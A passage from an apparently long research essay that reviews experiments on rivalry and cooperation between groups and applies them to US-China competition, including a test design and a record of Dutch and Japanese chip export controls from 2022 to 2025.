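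Efferson and colleagues also simulated how such habits might have evolved. Neither repeated dealings nor competition between groups reliably produced cooperation on its own, but the two together often produced the pattern seen in Papua New Guinea, where generosity grew within groups and shrank between them. The simulations offer one possible origin for this pattern, although nobody knows much about the conditions in which early humans lived.

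Regular contact can change how people respond to outsiders. In *The evolution of universal cooperation* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2023), two groups of four played for 20 rounds. In each round, players could keep a unit, put it in a fund that returned 0.5 to each member of their own group, or put it in a shared fund that returned 0.375 to all eight players. Afterwards, each player could give up one unit to give a partner three. In some sessions the partner always came from the player's own group, and in others the partner could come from either group.

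When partners came only from the same group, people contributed to the shared good 52% of the time and to their own group's good 37% of the time. When partners could come from any group, the figures were 73% and 20%. The payments people made later help explain the difference. When groups mixed, people were more likely to reward a partner who had contributed to the shared good than one who had contributed only to a single group, whereas they rewarded both equally when partners came only from their own group.

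Even the 52% is much higher than support for the shared pool in Amsterdam. Players in the experiment by Gross and colleagues played a series of rounds and could earn rewards for contributing, and their shared good produced 50% more in total than a group's own good. These conditions encourage cooperation, but the groups were not competing, and neither could cut off contact with the other, whereas real rivals often can.

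### When scarcity and fear turn cooperation into conflict

*Peaceful alternatives to asymmetric conflict*, a thesis by Reddmann (2024), includes an experiment conducted with Gross, Zsombor Méder and De Dreu on what people do when their own group's good becomes unreliable. The experiment assigned 168 participants to groups of three attackers or three defenders. Each participant had 30 units a round to keep, put into a good for their own group, or spend on the conflict. If the attackers outspent the defenders, they took everything the defenders had kept or earned. Otherwise, the attackers lost what they had spent.

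Contributions to a group's own good produced a steady return in some rounds and a randomly high or low return, with the same average, in others. Attackers with an unreliable return contributed about 4.2 fewer units to their own good and spent 1.4 more on attack. They kept most of what they withdrew, so uncertainty reduced cooperation within the attacking group more than it increased aggression. Defenders still responded by spending more on defense and less on their own good. Pressure on one group can therefore reduce cooperation within a neighboring group that isn't under pressure itself.

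Strictly speaking, this tested uncertainty, since the average return never fell. De Dreu and colleagues describe related experiments in which players risked losing whatever they hadn't spent. That risk made attacks stronger and more successful.

People can also harm another group because they care about their own. *Intergroup Conflict as a By-Product of Parochial Prosociality* describes two experiments, with 132 and 210 participants, in which players chose between goods for their own group, some of which hurt another group. Some players chose the harmful good when it gave their group more or divided the benefits more equally. The injured group then retaliated, which could start a damaging cycle even though nobody had wanted to hurt anyone at first.

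Fear can have a similar effect. De Dreu and colleagues review experiments in which participants spent money to strike first because they expected an attack, and conclude that much of this aggression is defensive. They also report that a threat from outsiders increases cooperation within the group. On this evidence, the within-bloc and cross-bloc predictions should both hold best when each side believes the other is about to harm it.

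### When both groups face the same danger

The best-known attempt to reconcile rivals with a shared problem took place at an American summer camp in 1954. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and colleagues divided 22 boys into two groups and had them compete, and the groups were soon raiding each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals didn't end the hostility. Sherif's team then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, including a failure of the camp's water supply. Relations improved gradually over a series of these tasks. The experiment involved only one pair of groups, and the researchers had created both the conflict and the problems that eased it, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

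Flade, Klar and Imhoff found that a common enemy makes people less inclined to sort each other into separate groups, even when the enemy doesn't directly threaten them. But people who see someone differently won't necessarily pay to help them. A common enemy also differs from a flood or an epidemic because it gives people another group to unite against.

Experiments on shared dangers in general have had mixed results. In *Unity or Estrangement Under Crises?*, Miao, Liu and colleagues found that a common threat encouraged cooperation between groups when people thought resources were plentiful, but failed to do so, or even discouraged it, when they thought resources were scarce. Their *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity* (2024) found that describing a crisis as a threat to safety promoted cooperation between groups, while describing it as a threat to resources hampered it. An epidemic, for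 example, endangers everyone's health but can also start a contest for limited vaccines.

Previous relations between groups also affect how they respond to a common danger, according to *Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025), so hostile groups may not react as friendly or unfamiliar ones do. A shared danger can also turn people's attention to their own country. *Common threats promote patriotism* (2026) reports three studies, with 955 participants, of how such threats affect people's attitudes toward it. Patriotism needn't involve hostility to foreigners, but it could encourage a country to look for its own solution.

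A threat may also motivate people more when it comes from a rival. In *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, Barclay and Benard (2020) had 120 people in Canada play a 20-round game in groups of three. Each round, a group had some chance of losing its recent earnings, which members could reduce by contributing. Half the groups read that a rival business might put them out of business, and the other half read that they might run out of money in an uncertain economy. The payoffs were identical, but people contributed more when the threat was a rival.

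This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that groups tried just as hard to beat a random number as to beat another group. In that experiment, though, groups hoped for a bonus, whereas Barclay and Benard's groups feared losing what they had. Their experiment measured cooperation only within groups. Players could also pay to exaggerate the danger their teammates saw, and high-ranking players exaggerated the threat from a rival more than low-ranking ones did. Leaders who want their side to cooperate may therefore have a reason to talk more about the rival than about a danger both sides share.

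### When rivalry should prevent cooperation

These results are easier to compare in terms of how much each side cares about the other's gains. Let *w* be the value that one side places on a unit gained by its rival, relative to a unit of its own. If *w* is 1, the side values both equally. If *w* is 0, it is indifferent to the rival's gains, and if *w* is negative, it prefers the rival to lose. Cooperation is worthwhile for a side if its own net gain plus *w* times its rival's net gain is greater than zero.

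In this invented example, a danger would cost each side 10, and somebody can remove it for 6. The first two rows below show other kinds of help for comparison.

| Action | Own net gain | Rival's net gain | Worthwhile if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the rival something both want | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| Helping the rival at no cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Removing the danger alone | 4 | 10 | −0.4 |
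| Removing it together and splitting the cost | 7 | 7 | −1 |

Giving up something that both sides want requires caring more about the rival than about oneself, which is rare even between friends. Helping without giving anything up requires only a little goodwill, but most football fans refused to help a historic rival even in this way. Removing a shared danger can make sense even for a side that wishes its rival ill. If the two sides split the burden, each would refuse only if it valued the other's losses as highly as its own gains.

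A single number can't capture everything people do. The football fans' reluctance to help rose with hostility but their willingness to harm didn't, so they didn't treat refusing help and doing harm as equivalent. Free riding can also prevent cooperation, even when relations are good. Each side would do better still if the other removed the danger and paid the whole 6, so it may hold out for that. A failure to cooperate against a shared danger therefore doesn't by itself show that rivalry was the cause.

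Rivalry can also change how each side counts its gains. Selling a chipmaking tool benefits both buyer and seller, but the seller's government may count the sale as a loss if it sees the buyer's progress as a threat. Both countries have an interest in preventing an advanced AI accident that would hurt them both, but an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like a concession to whichever country is behind.

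Rivalry should therefore sharply reduce cooperation between the blocs where each side sees the other's gain as its own loss, as with advanced chips and the tools that make them. It should have much less effect where both sides believe they face the same danger and that neither would gain an advantage by helping to remove it.

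## How to turn laboratory results into a test on countries

The people in these experiments were mostly students and online volunteers playing for small sums. A trade minister deciding whether ASML may sell a machine to China has to consider parliament, a large employer and several allies. Rivalry might push the minister in the same direction as it pushes a student, but we can only test that prediction against the record of what governments did. The predictions are more likely to fit if politicians behave like students and governments behave like individuals.

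### Politicians in the laboratory

Butler and Kousser (2015), in *How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games?*, had 37 American state legislators and 31 students play the same game. Each player at a table of four or five could take up to 100 points from a common fund, and the experimenters doubled what was left and divided it equally. Legislators took 16.4 points on average and students took 25.2. Four minutes of discussion cut the students' takings from 24 points to 9. The legislators' takings fell only from 16 to 12, a drop that could be due to chance.

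The legislators may have had less room to improve. They had also known for longer that the session was about cooperation, and they played in front of colleagues they would have to work with again. They weren't always generous. In one version, the experimenters multiplied the fund by only 1.5 and told only some of the players at each table. Legislators who knew this took 39.4 points more than when everybody knew the fund would triple.

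Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, come closer to parochial cooperation. They asked 1,109 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States to divide an imaginary 1,000 dollars, euros or francs with a partner, who could accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Politicians offered an average of 643 to citizens who supported their own party and 527 to citizens on the opposing side. With fellow politicians, the averages were 505 and 449. Politicians favored their own side in all five countries. The gap was about half as large with fellow politicians, though the evidence for that difference is statistically weak. People who often have to work with opponents may learn to favor their own side less, and the same could be true of diplomats.

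Experienced negotiators can be harder to satisfy, however. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues had 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years' experience, bargain over a $100 prize. The leaders would accept no less than $31 on average, compared with $25 for students, and leaders with more experience demanded more. The leaders also offered more than the students did, $43 against $39. If this carries over to AI, a safety agreement that benefits both countries could still fail because one of them thinks it is giving up too much.

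None of these experiments made the rivalry between groups stronger or weaker, so none tests either prediction on politicians. Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons of how political elites and ordinary people responded to the same experimental change, and found a significant difference in only 19. In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) removed 23 comparisons that they considered unsuitable, and found that only 28 of the other 139 changes had a detectable effect on ordinary people. If a change affects neither group, the two will look alike. Among those 28, elites and the public differed 43% of the time. It is reasonable to guess that rivalry moves politicians in the same direction as students, but we can learn very little from these studies about the size of the effect.

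### Is a government a player?

Powell (2017), in *Research Bets and Behavioral IR*, raises a more basic problem. The actors in most theories of international relations are states, ministries and parties, not individuals. A researcher can assume that a state has the preferences of a typical experimental subject, but evidence about individuals only weakly supports that assumption. Or the researcher can build a theory from the individuals inside the state, which means explaining how a minister, a parliament and a licensing office reach one decision. Powell notes that scholars have long attempted this, mostly without success. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) similarly argues that groups make most foreign policy decisions and that we still know little about how their members' biases combine.

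Studies of groups that act as a single player partly bridge the gap between laboratory results and countries. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) pooled 130 comparisons from games in which players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Groups generally competed more with each other than individuals did. The difference was larger when members made a joint decision, when players could talk freely and when their interests conflicted severely. These conditions fit a cabinet discussing chip exports better than a student alone at a screen. The difference was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent return whatever treatment it received. The paper attributes the difference to greater fear and greed between groups, so experiments on individuals may understate how hard it is for the blocs to cooperate with each other.

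*Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* reports a related experiment in which competition was highest between two groups and lowest between two individuals. Two presidents meeting alone may therefore agree more easily than their delegations do, though each still answers to a government at home.

Discussion within a group doesn't seem to cancel out its members' biases. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) tested this in three large experiments on biases that could make conflict more likely. One such bias was reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because the other side made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a hierarchy.

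There is also evidence from real decisions. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used the biographies of 1,134 participants to estimate how inclined each was to favor force. Presidents chose conflict more often when hawkish advisers dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. Personal dispositions therefore have some effect on what a state does. But the study covers one country during one rivalry, and presidents choose their advisers, so cause and effect are hard to separate even with careful checks. Kertzer worked on both of these studies and on the comparison of elites with the public, so the three are not independent confirmations.

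Some scholars would question how Powell draws the line between individuals and states. In *The state as person in international theory*, Wendt (2004) argues that states really have intentions, because theories that treat them as purposeful actors work so well that it would be a miracle if the actors were fictional. A reply, *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), questions whether any state is as unified as Wendt's account requires.

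We can run the test without settling this objection. The test requires only that governments' decisions change with rivalry in some regular way, and we can check the record to see whether they do. The objection matters more if the predictions fail. If allies drift apart as the rivalry grows, the experiments could still be right about people, and the mistake would be in applying them to states.

### The order of the test

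Anyone who looks at the record before choosing dates and measures can easily pick ones that suit the conclusion. The following order is safer.

1. Name the groups.
2. Date the changes in rivalry.
3. Choose the outcomes to measure.
4. Decide what would count against each prediction.
5. Look at the record.

The groups are the two blocs, and their membership has to stay fixed. If a country stopped counting as part of the American bloc whenever it refused to follow Washington, the remaining members would always appear to cooperate.

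Shared stakes also matter. In *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, three-person sets competed more with one another when the members of each set shared a common fate. The allies share the security from denial but not the lost sales, so the experiments give less reason to expect them to act together where the costs fall on a single member.

We should measure rivalry separately from cooperation. If we dated increases in rivalry by the breakdown of talks, the cross-bloc prediction would be true by definition. It is better to use hostile acts by one government against the other, such as new export controls, tariffs and sanctions. On this basis, rivalry clearly increased in October 2022, when America imposed controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and decreased in autumn 2025, when both governments suspended some of their measures in a trade truce.

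Decreases in rivalry are as useful for the test as increases, because cooperation that rivalry causes should weaken when the rivalry eases. Whether governments take new steps is better evidence than whether old rules remain, since rules can stay in force through inertia. Comparing the twelve months before the date of each change in rivalry with the twelve months after gives ministries some time to respond.

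### Measuring allied export controls

The first measure is delay, the number of months between an American rule taking effect and an ally's rule on the same items doing so. Announcements don't count because a factory can keep stockpiling machines until the rule is in force. If the ally still has no rule after 14 months, the delay is recorded as "at least 14", because leaving that case out would make the allies look faster than they are.

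Overlap in scope is the share of the items on the American list that the ally also controls, counting only items that its own firms make. Suppose the list has ten kinds of machine, the ally's firms make five of them, and the ally controls three of those five. The overlap is then 60%. The other five are excluded because banning them would not reduce the ally's sales, so a ban would not show how willing the ally is to cooperate. Repairs and spare parts need a separate count, because a country can stop selling a machine but continue to service those already sold.

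Backfilling is harder to count. The measure should include only sales where both the type of item and the buyer are now off limits to American firms. An ally's total sales to China may rise for other reasons, because Chinese factories may be stockpiling before a rule arrives or expanding their production of older chips. Companies rarely publish sales in enough detail to separate these cases, so the evidence will often be incomplete.

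The last measure is whether the step followed a threat, meaning a stated penalty for not acting, such as an extraterritorial rule, a tariff or a bill in Congress with a deadline.

### Why matching controls don't reveal a motive

In the earlier example of three toolmaking countries, each one that stopped selling did some good. If instead any one of them could supply everything China needs, denial would succeed only if all three held back, which would make it a weakest-link good. Selling earns a country 10. The table gives the payoffs in this case for a country that expects the other two to hold back.

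| Value the country places on denial | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from selling | Payoff from selling with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 5 |

If selling is worth 10, a country that values denial at 6 sells, and one that values it at 12 does not. If Washington penalizes sellers by 5, selling is worth only 5, so neither sells.

Stronger rivalry could have raised the value the first country places on denial from 6 to 12, or the penalty could have changed its behavior while that value stayed at 6. Both would look the same from outside, so alignment alone can't show whether rivalry or pressure was responsible.

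Some allies that act after a threat may have been willing all along. A country that values denial at 12 gives up a guaranteed 10 by holding back, and gets the 12 only if the other two countries also hold back. It therefore has to be more than 83% sure that both will (10 divided by 12). If it thinks each has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that both will is 81%, so it sells. With the penalty in place, it needs to be only 42% sure. A willing ally might even welcome an American threat, because the threat makes holding back less risky and makes the others more likely to hold back too.

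The size of the threat is more informative. A penalty has to exceed 4 to stop the country that values denial at 6. If rivalry raises that value to 8, a penalty of just over 2 is enough. The within-bloc prediction therefore implies that, as the rivalry grows, Washington should need smaller threats to obtain the same step. If it needs larger ones, that counts against the prediction, unless the sales at stake have also grown.

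### Measuring consolidation in China

The main danger on the Chinese side is mistaking a larger effort for a more cooperative one. Suppose ten cities each run a computing center with 1,000 AI chips. If every city doubles its center, China has more chips, but the cities pool no more than before. If the cities instead connect their existing centers so that one developer can train a model on all 10,000 chips, pooling increases without any new chips.

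The measure should therefore use shares rather than totals. For money, chips, talent and direction, it should record how much is pooled through a joint fund, a shared facility or a single plan, and how many organizations still do the same job separately. Each of the four should be measured on its own, because Beijing could ration chips centrally while companies continue to poach one another's engineers.

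The within-bloc prediction is about cooperation, not success. Five companies working on rival chip designs therefore count as less cooperative than a single national team, even though they may find a better design by duplicating work.

An order from Beijing, like a threat from Washington, can produce cooperation that isn't voluntary. If companies share a computing center because a ministry told them to, the sharing shows the ministry's power over them. Sharing that begins before any instruction, or goes beyond what was required, is better evidence of voluntary cooperation.

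### Measuring talks between the blocs

Jost and colleagues classified presidents' decisions by hand on a scale from diplomatic cooperation to conflict. A simpler scale is enough to classify contacts about the risks of advanced AI. The table's examples come from US–Soviet contacts.

| Score | Level of contact | Cold War example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No contact | – |
| 1 | One meeting | The Glassboro summit of 1967, which ended without an arms agreement |
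| 2 | Scheduled meetings | The strategic arms talks that began in 1969 |
| 3 | Agreed text | The 1985 joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won |
| 4 | Working mechanism | The hotline of 1963 |
| 5 | Verified restraint | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with inspections |

The score for each period is the highest level still in operation. A series of meetings no longer counts as a 2 once it is canceled, and a hotline doesn't count as a 4 if nobody answers it. Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" after the Shenzhen summit is evidence that the two sides met, not that they agreed on a text, so by itself it scores no more than 1.

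Governments don't have to climb the scale one step at a time. The hotline, for example, came six years before the strategic arms talks. The steps also aren't equal in size, since agreeing to inspections is a far greater commitment than agreeing to meet again. An average score of 2.5 would therefore mean very little, though it still makes sense to ask whether the score rose or fell.

Official and unofficial contacts need separate scores because scientists and retired officials may keep meeting while their governments refuse to. A single score would hide either the refusal or the meetings.

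### What would count against each prediction

Evidence from the American bloc counts against the within-bloc prediction if, after rivalry increases, allies take as long as before to follow American rules, cover no more of the items and backfill just as much. It also counts against the prediction if allies take the same steps only under heavier threats. If all we know is that a step followed a threat, it doesn't count for or against the prediction. Evidence from China counts against it if resources remain as scattered as before, or if companies pool them only when told to.

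If the score for talks holds steady or rises after rivalry increases, that is evidence against the cross-bloc prediction. A score of 0 both before and after is not evidence either way. The experiments also imply that rivalry should damage the trade in advanced chips more than safety talks. If safety talks collapsed while the chip trade flourished, the result would fit the cross-bloc prediction in part, but not the reasoning behind it.

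Some results will be mixed. For example, an ally might act faster but cover fewer items. Reporting both results separately is fairer than combining them into a single number, which would depend on how much weight each one gets.

### How the test can mislead

Researchers in a laboratory can compare groups that have a rival with groups that don't, but there is no version of the 2020s without the US–China rivalry to use as a comparison. Comparing the years before and after an increase in rivalry is a poor substitute because other things changed too. For instance, AI models became far more capable over the same period, which could have made both governments keener on safety talks whatever they thought of each other.

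Testing a prediction on several allies and dates helps, though less than it seems. If cooperation is as likely to rise as to fall after any event, a prediction about its direction will be right half the time by luck, and right after four independent events in a row one time in 16. But the events aren't fully independent, because governments often respond to each other's last move. If the Netherlands and Japan both tighten their rules soon after the same American request, their decisions are closer to one observation than to two.

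The choice of dates can produce almost any result. If safety talks scored 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 in six successive half-years, a writer could report a collapse by comparing the second half-year with the fourth, a recovery by comparing the fourth with the sixth, or no change by comparing the first with the third.

Two defensible ways of counting can give very different results, even when nobody is trying to mislead. Guntermann and Lenz published their plan before analyzing Kertzer's collection. After they dropped the comparisons they thought unsuitable, elites and the public still differed in about 12% of cases. When they also combined similar comparisons from the same study, the figure was 23%.

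Another weakness of testing events up to December 2026 is that the events are already known. Anyone choosing dates now does so knowing how the Shenzhen summit went. Researchers can still apply the same rule to every change in rivalry, including those that don't fit the prediction, and then move all the dates by six months to check whether the result holds.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Sheffer and colleagues point out that much political bargaining happens in private, and that participants often have strategic reasons for what they later reveal. In 1962, for example, the United States privately promised to remove its missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. Anyone relying on that year's newspapers would have missed a large part of the bargain. The most recent meeting in Jost and colleagues' data was 36 years old when they published, so a comparable record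 of today's decisions may be decades away.

Gaps in the public record bias the test toward both predictions. If Washington and Beijing had a secret understanding, the score for talks would be too low and rivalry would look more damaging than it was. A private threat to an ally would make a forced step look voluntary. When the record shows no agreement or threat, the entry should therefore be "no known agreement" or "no known threat", and a prediction that succeeds only because of those entries has weak support.

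## Checking allied export controls on chips and tools, 2022 to 2025

America's allies had already restricted some sales to China before October 2022. In July 2019, the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a license for selling EUV equipment to SMIC, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If the within-bloc prediction is right, the allies should have willingly gone beyond these earlier restrictions once the rivalry grew.

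### The October 2022 rules

Washington had until then mostly restricted individual Chinese companies, such as Huawei, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains. On October 7, 2022, it began restricting the whole country. The Commerce Department's export control office set out the new rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They required a license for each of the following:

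- selling high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to anyone in China;
- selling certain tools that are useful only for making advanced chips;
- selling any tool, however ordinary, to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips;
- helping such a factory, for example by repairing its machines, if the helper is an American person or company.

The Bureau would normally refuse a license if a Chinese company owned the factory, and would decide case by case if a foreign company owned it. The rules on tools took effect immediately, the rules on help from Americans after five days, and the rules on chips after two weeks.

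"Advanced" meant processors at the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or newer, working memory at 18 nanometers or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Many tools can make both advanced and less advanced chips. SMIC's 14-nanometer factories could no longer buy such tools from American companies, but its 28-nanometer factories could. The American government therefore had to know what each factory was making, and a machine sold legally to one factory could end up in another.

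### Why Washington went first

In its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the new chip control as "unilateral" and promises to replace it if a multilateral body adopts an equivalent. The Bureau consulted close allies beforehand but didn't wait for them.

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so delay would have let them buy more. Washington also wanted to show its allies that it wouldn't ask them to bear costs it refused to bear itself.

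The United States could impose controls before its allies did because nearly every Chinese chip factory used American equipment, including 11 types of advanced tool that nobody else made. But this advantage might not last. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had little reason to spend billions developing rivals to American tools before the rules, but a large Chinese market without American competitors would have given them a reason.

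A country that stops selling first can also win over an ally that is willing to stop but unsure that others will. In the earlier example, a willing country needed to be 83% sure that both other suppliers would hold back. It was only 81% sure, so it sold. Once one of the two has stopped selling, the country only needs to be sure of the other. It is 90% sure that the other will hold back, which is enough for it to hold back too, without being threatened.

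### Reconstructing the deal of January 2023

In late January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the US controls. None of the three governments published the terms, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal". The governments had reason to be discreet, since China had previously used trade restrictions to punish other countries. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the terms included limits on advanced lithography machines and a promise to prevent backfilling. We have to infer the rest from the rules each country then issued.

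Japan's trade ministry released its draft rule on March 31 (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*), and the final version took effect on July 23 (CSIS, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*). It required licenses for 23 types of tool. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists 11 for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Most of the tools are used in factories making chips at 10 to 14 nanometers or smaller, and the rule affected about ten Japanese suppliers, including Tokyo Electron and Nikon, according to DIGITIMES.

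The Dutch list was shorter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) itemizes it:

- advanced lithography machines;
- pellicles, the thin covers that protect an EUV machine's master pattern from dust, and the equipment for making them;
- three kinds of tool for growing or depositing very thin layers;
- the related software and technology.

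The lithography entry covered ASML's three best immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, but not the older NXT:1970i and 1980i. The minister announced the plan to parliament on March 8, and the rule took effect on September 1, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rule, and the Dutch government called its own "country-neutral". But Japan simplified licensing for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s new chip equipment export rules take effect*. Japan's rule resulted from talks with Washington and The Hague about restricting exports to China, according to Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing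 Equipment and Technology* (2023).

Japan's controls took effect nine and a half months after October 7, 2022, and the Netherlands' almost eleven months after. Chinese factories used the delay to buy equipment. According to a *Financial Times* analysis cited in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

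This was not a small concession, despite the slow start. No American company makes machines that compete with ASML's immersion tools, so by restricting them the Dutch gave up sales that American companies had no equivalent of. Japan also restricted immersion machines of the kind Nikon sells.

The deal still had gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories. It also would not blacklist particular Chinese companies or specifically restrict supplies to Chinese toolmakers. The United States usually refused licenses by default, but Japan did not plan to.

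### What the law lets allies do

Some of these gaps have a legal explanation. Most allies built their export controls around the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary body that replaced CoCom after the Cold War. Its members agree on a common list of military and dual-use goods, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. Adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years. The founding document also rules out directing the arrangement against any particular state.

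The Wassenaar list also did not cover the machines in dispute when the three governments made their deal. It covered lithography tools that used light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometers or could print features of 45 nanometers or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometers. To estimate the smallest feature a tool can print, the list multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides by the lens's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's immersion lenses have an aperture of 1.35, so the result is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometers, just above the limit. The formula does not account for multi-patterning, which prints smaller features by patterning a layer in several steps.

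Allies can impose export controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Dutch used an article of European Union law that lets member states control unlisted goods on public security grounds, and Japan used a 1949 trade law. Neither government needed new legislation, so both could have imposed these controls earlier, and legal limits can't explain much of the delay.

Legal differences help to explain the gaps in allied controls. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that generally can't buy controlled goods without a license. CSIS found that the EU and its members have no equivalent outside sanctions law, and that Japan's list covers only buyers connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allies also restrict their citizens' services only when those services relate to weapons of mass destruction. The United States applies a similar rule to services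 for chip factories, arguing that advanced chips could help to develop these weapons. No ally in the CSIS survey has adopted that interpretation.

No ally has a real counterpart to the Foreign Direct Product Rule either. When Japan tightened controls on chemicals bound for South Korea in 2019, some Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, where the controls didn't apply. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that toolmakers could also move production abroad to keep selling to China. It adds that all 27 EU members would have to agree before the European Commission could control chip technology.

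A government without a blacklist can still refuse a license for a particular customer without announcing it. Some allied restrictions on individual factories exist, so the public rules may understate what the allies have done.

### The older immersion machines

In October 2023 Washington required an American license for ASML to ship the NXT:1980i to advanced Chinese factories, although ASML builds the machine in the Netherlands and the Dutch had left it out of their own export controls. Che and Cao, in *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link*, describe analysts' fears that strict enforcement could even slow China's production of older chips.

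In September 2024, almost ten months after the American rule took effect, the Dutch government extended its own license requirement to ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines, so ASML now had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, cited security risks and the responsibilities that come with the country's "unique, leading position" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

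van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, describes this as the Dutch copying a restriction that America had already imposed. Klever may have agreed with the restriction, or may mainly have wanted decisions about ASML back in Dutch hands. A government with either motive would have done the same thing, so this step doesn't count for or against the within-bloc prediction.

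A further Dutch extension, from April 2025, covered some measuring and inspection equipment.

### The extraterritorial rule and the tiered chip rule

On December 2, 2024, the Commerce Department added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. It also claimed authority over far more foreign-made chipmaking tools. A tool of a controlled type, or any tool for a listed advanced factory, came under American law if it contained any American content or a single chip made with American technology. McGuire, a former White House and State Department official who favors tighter controls, told Congress that every practical tool meets that test (*Protecting the Foundation*, 2025).

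But the Department exempted tools from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted their own country-wide controls. South Korea wasn't on the list but could hope for an exemption if it passed equivalent controls. The exemption rewarded the 2023 rules, but Washington could still withdraw it.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, could buy American AI chips with few limits. Most other countries faced caps, and China remained barred. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. Favored access to chips might have encouraged allies to cooperate, just as a penalty might, but the rule ended too early to test this.

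### Was Kessler right about backfilling?

On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, defended a request for a larger budget before a House subcommittee, Axios (2025) reported. He complained that other countries were undermining American controls by backfilling, and threatened unilateral action if the Netherlands, Japan and others didn't cooperate. Two weeks earlier, congressional Democrats had been asking whether his bureau planned to turn away from the forums where it coordinates with allies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* (2025).

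*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, has the best data on the complaint. The committee wants much tighter controls, but it got its figures from the five largest toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. They sold $38 billion of tools and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their revenue rose from about 25% to 39%.

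That increase alone isn't evidence of backfilling. The three American companies made more than half of the 2024 sales. CSIS found that sales to China had also grown quickly before the controls, and attributed much of the later growth to Chinese factories stockpiling before the next round of controls.

Sales to Chinese companies then on an American restricted list are more relevant. I calculated the 2022 figures below from the committee's percentages.

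| Sales to listed Chinese companies | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The three American toolmakers | about $1.8 billion | $0.79 billion |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | less than $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

American sales to these companies fell by more than half while allied sales more than tripled, which at first glance supports Kessler's point.

Backfilling was probably smaller than these figures suggest. American companies lost about $1 billion in annual sales, while the two allied companies gained at least $2.8 billion, so lost American orders can account for little more than a third of the increase, unless American sales would otherwise have grown with the market. ASML made $2.98 billion of the allied sales, mostly from lithography machines that no American company offers. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is therefore a rough upper limit on direct backfilling by the two companies, and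 some of its products have no American competitor either.

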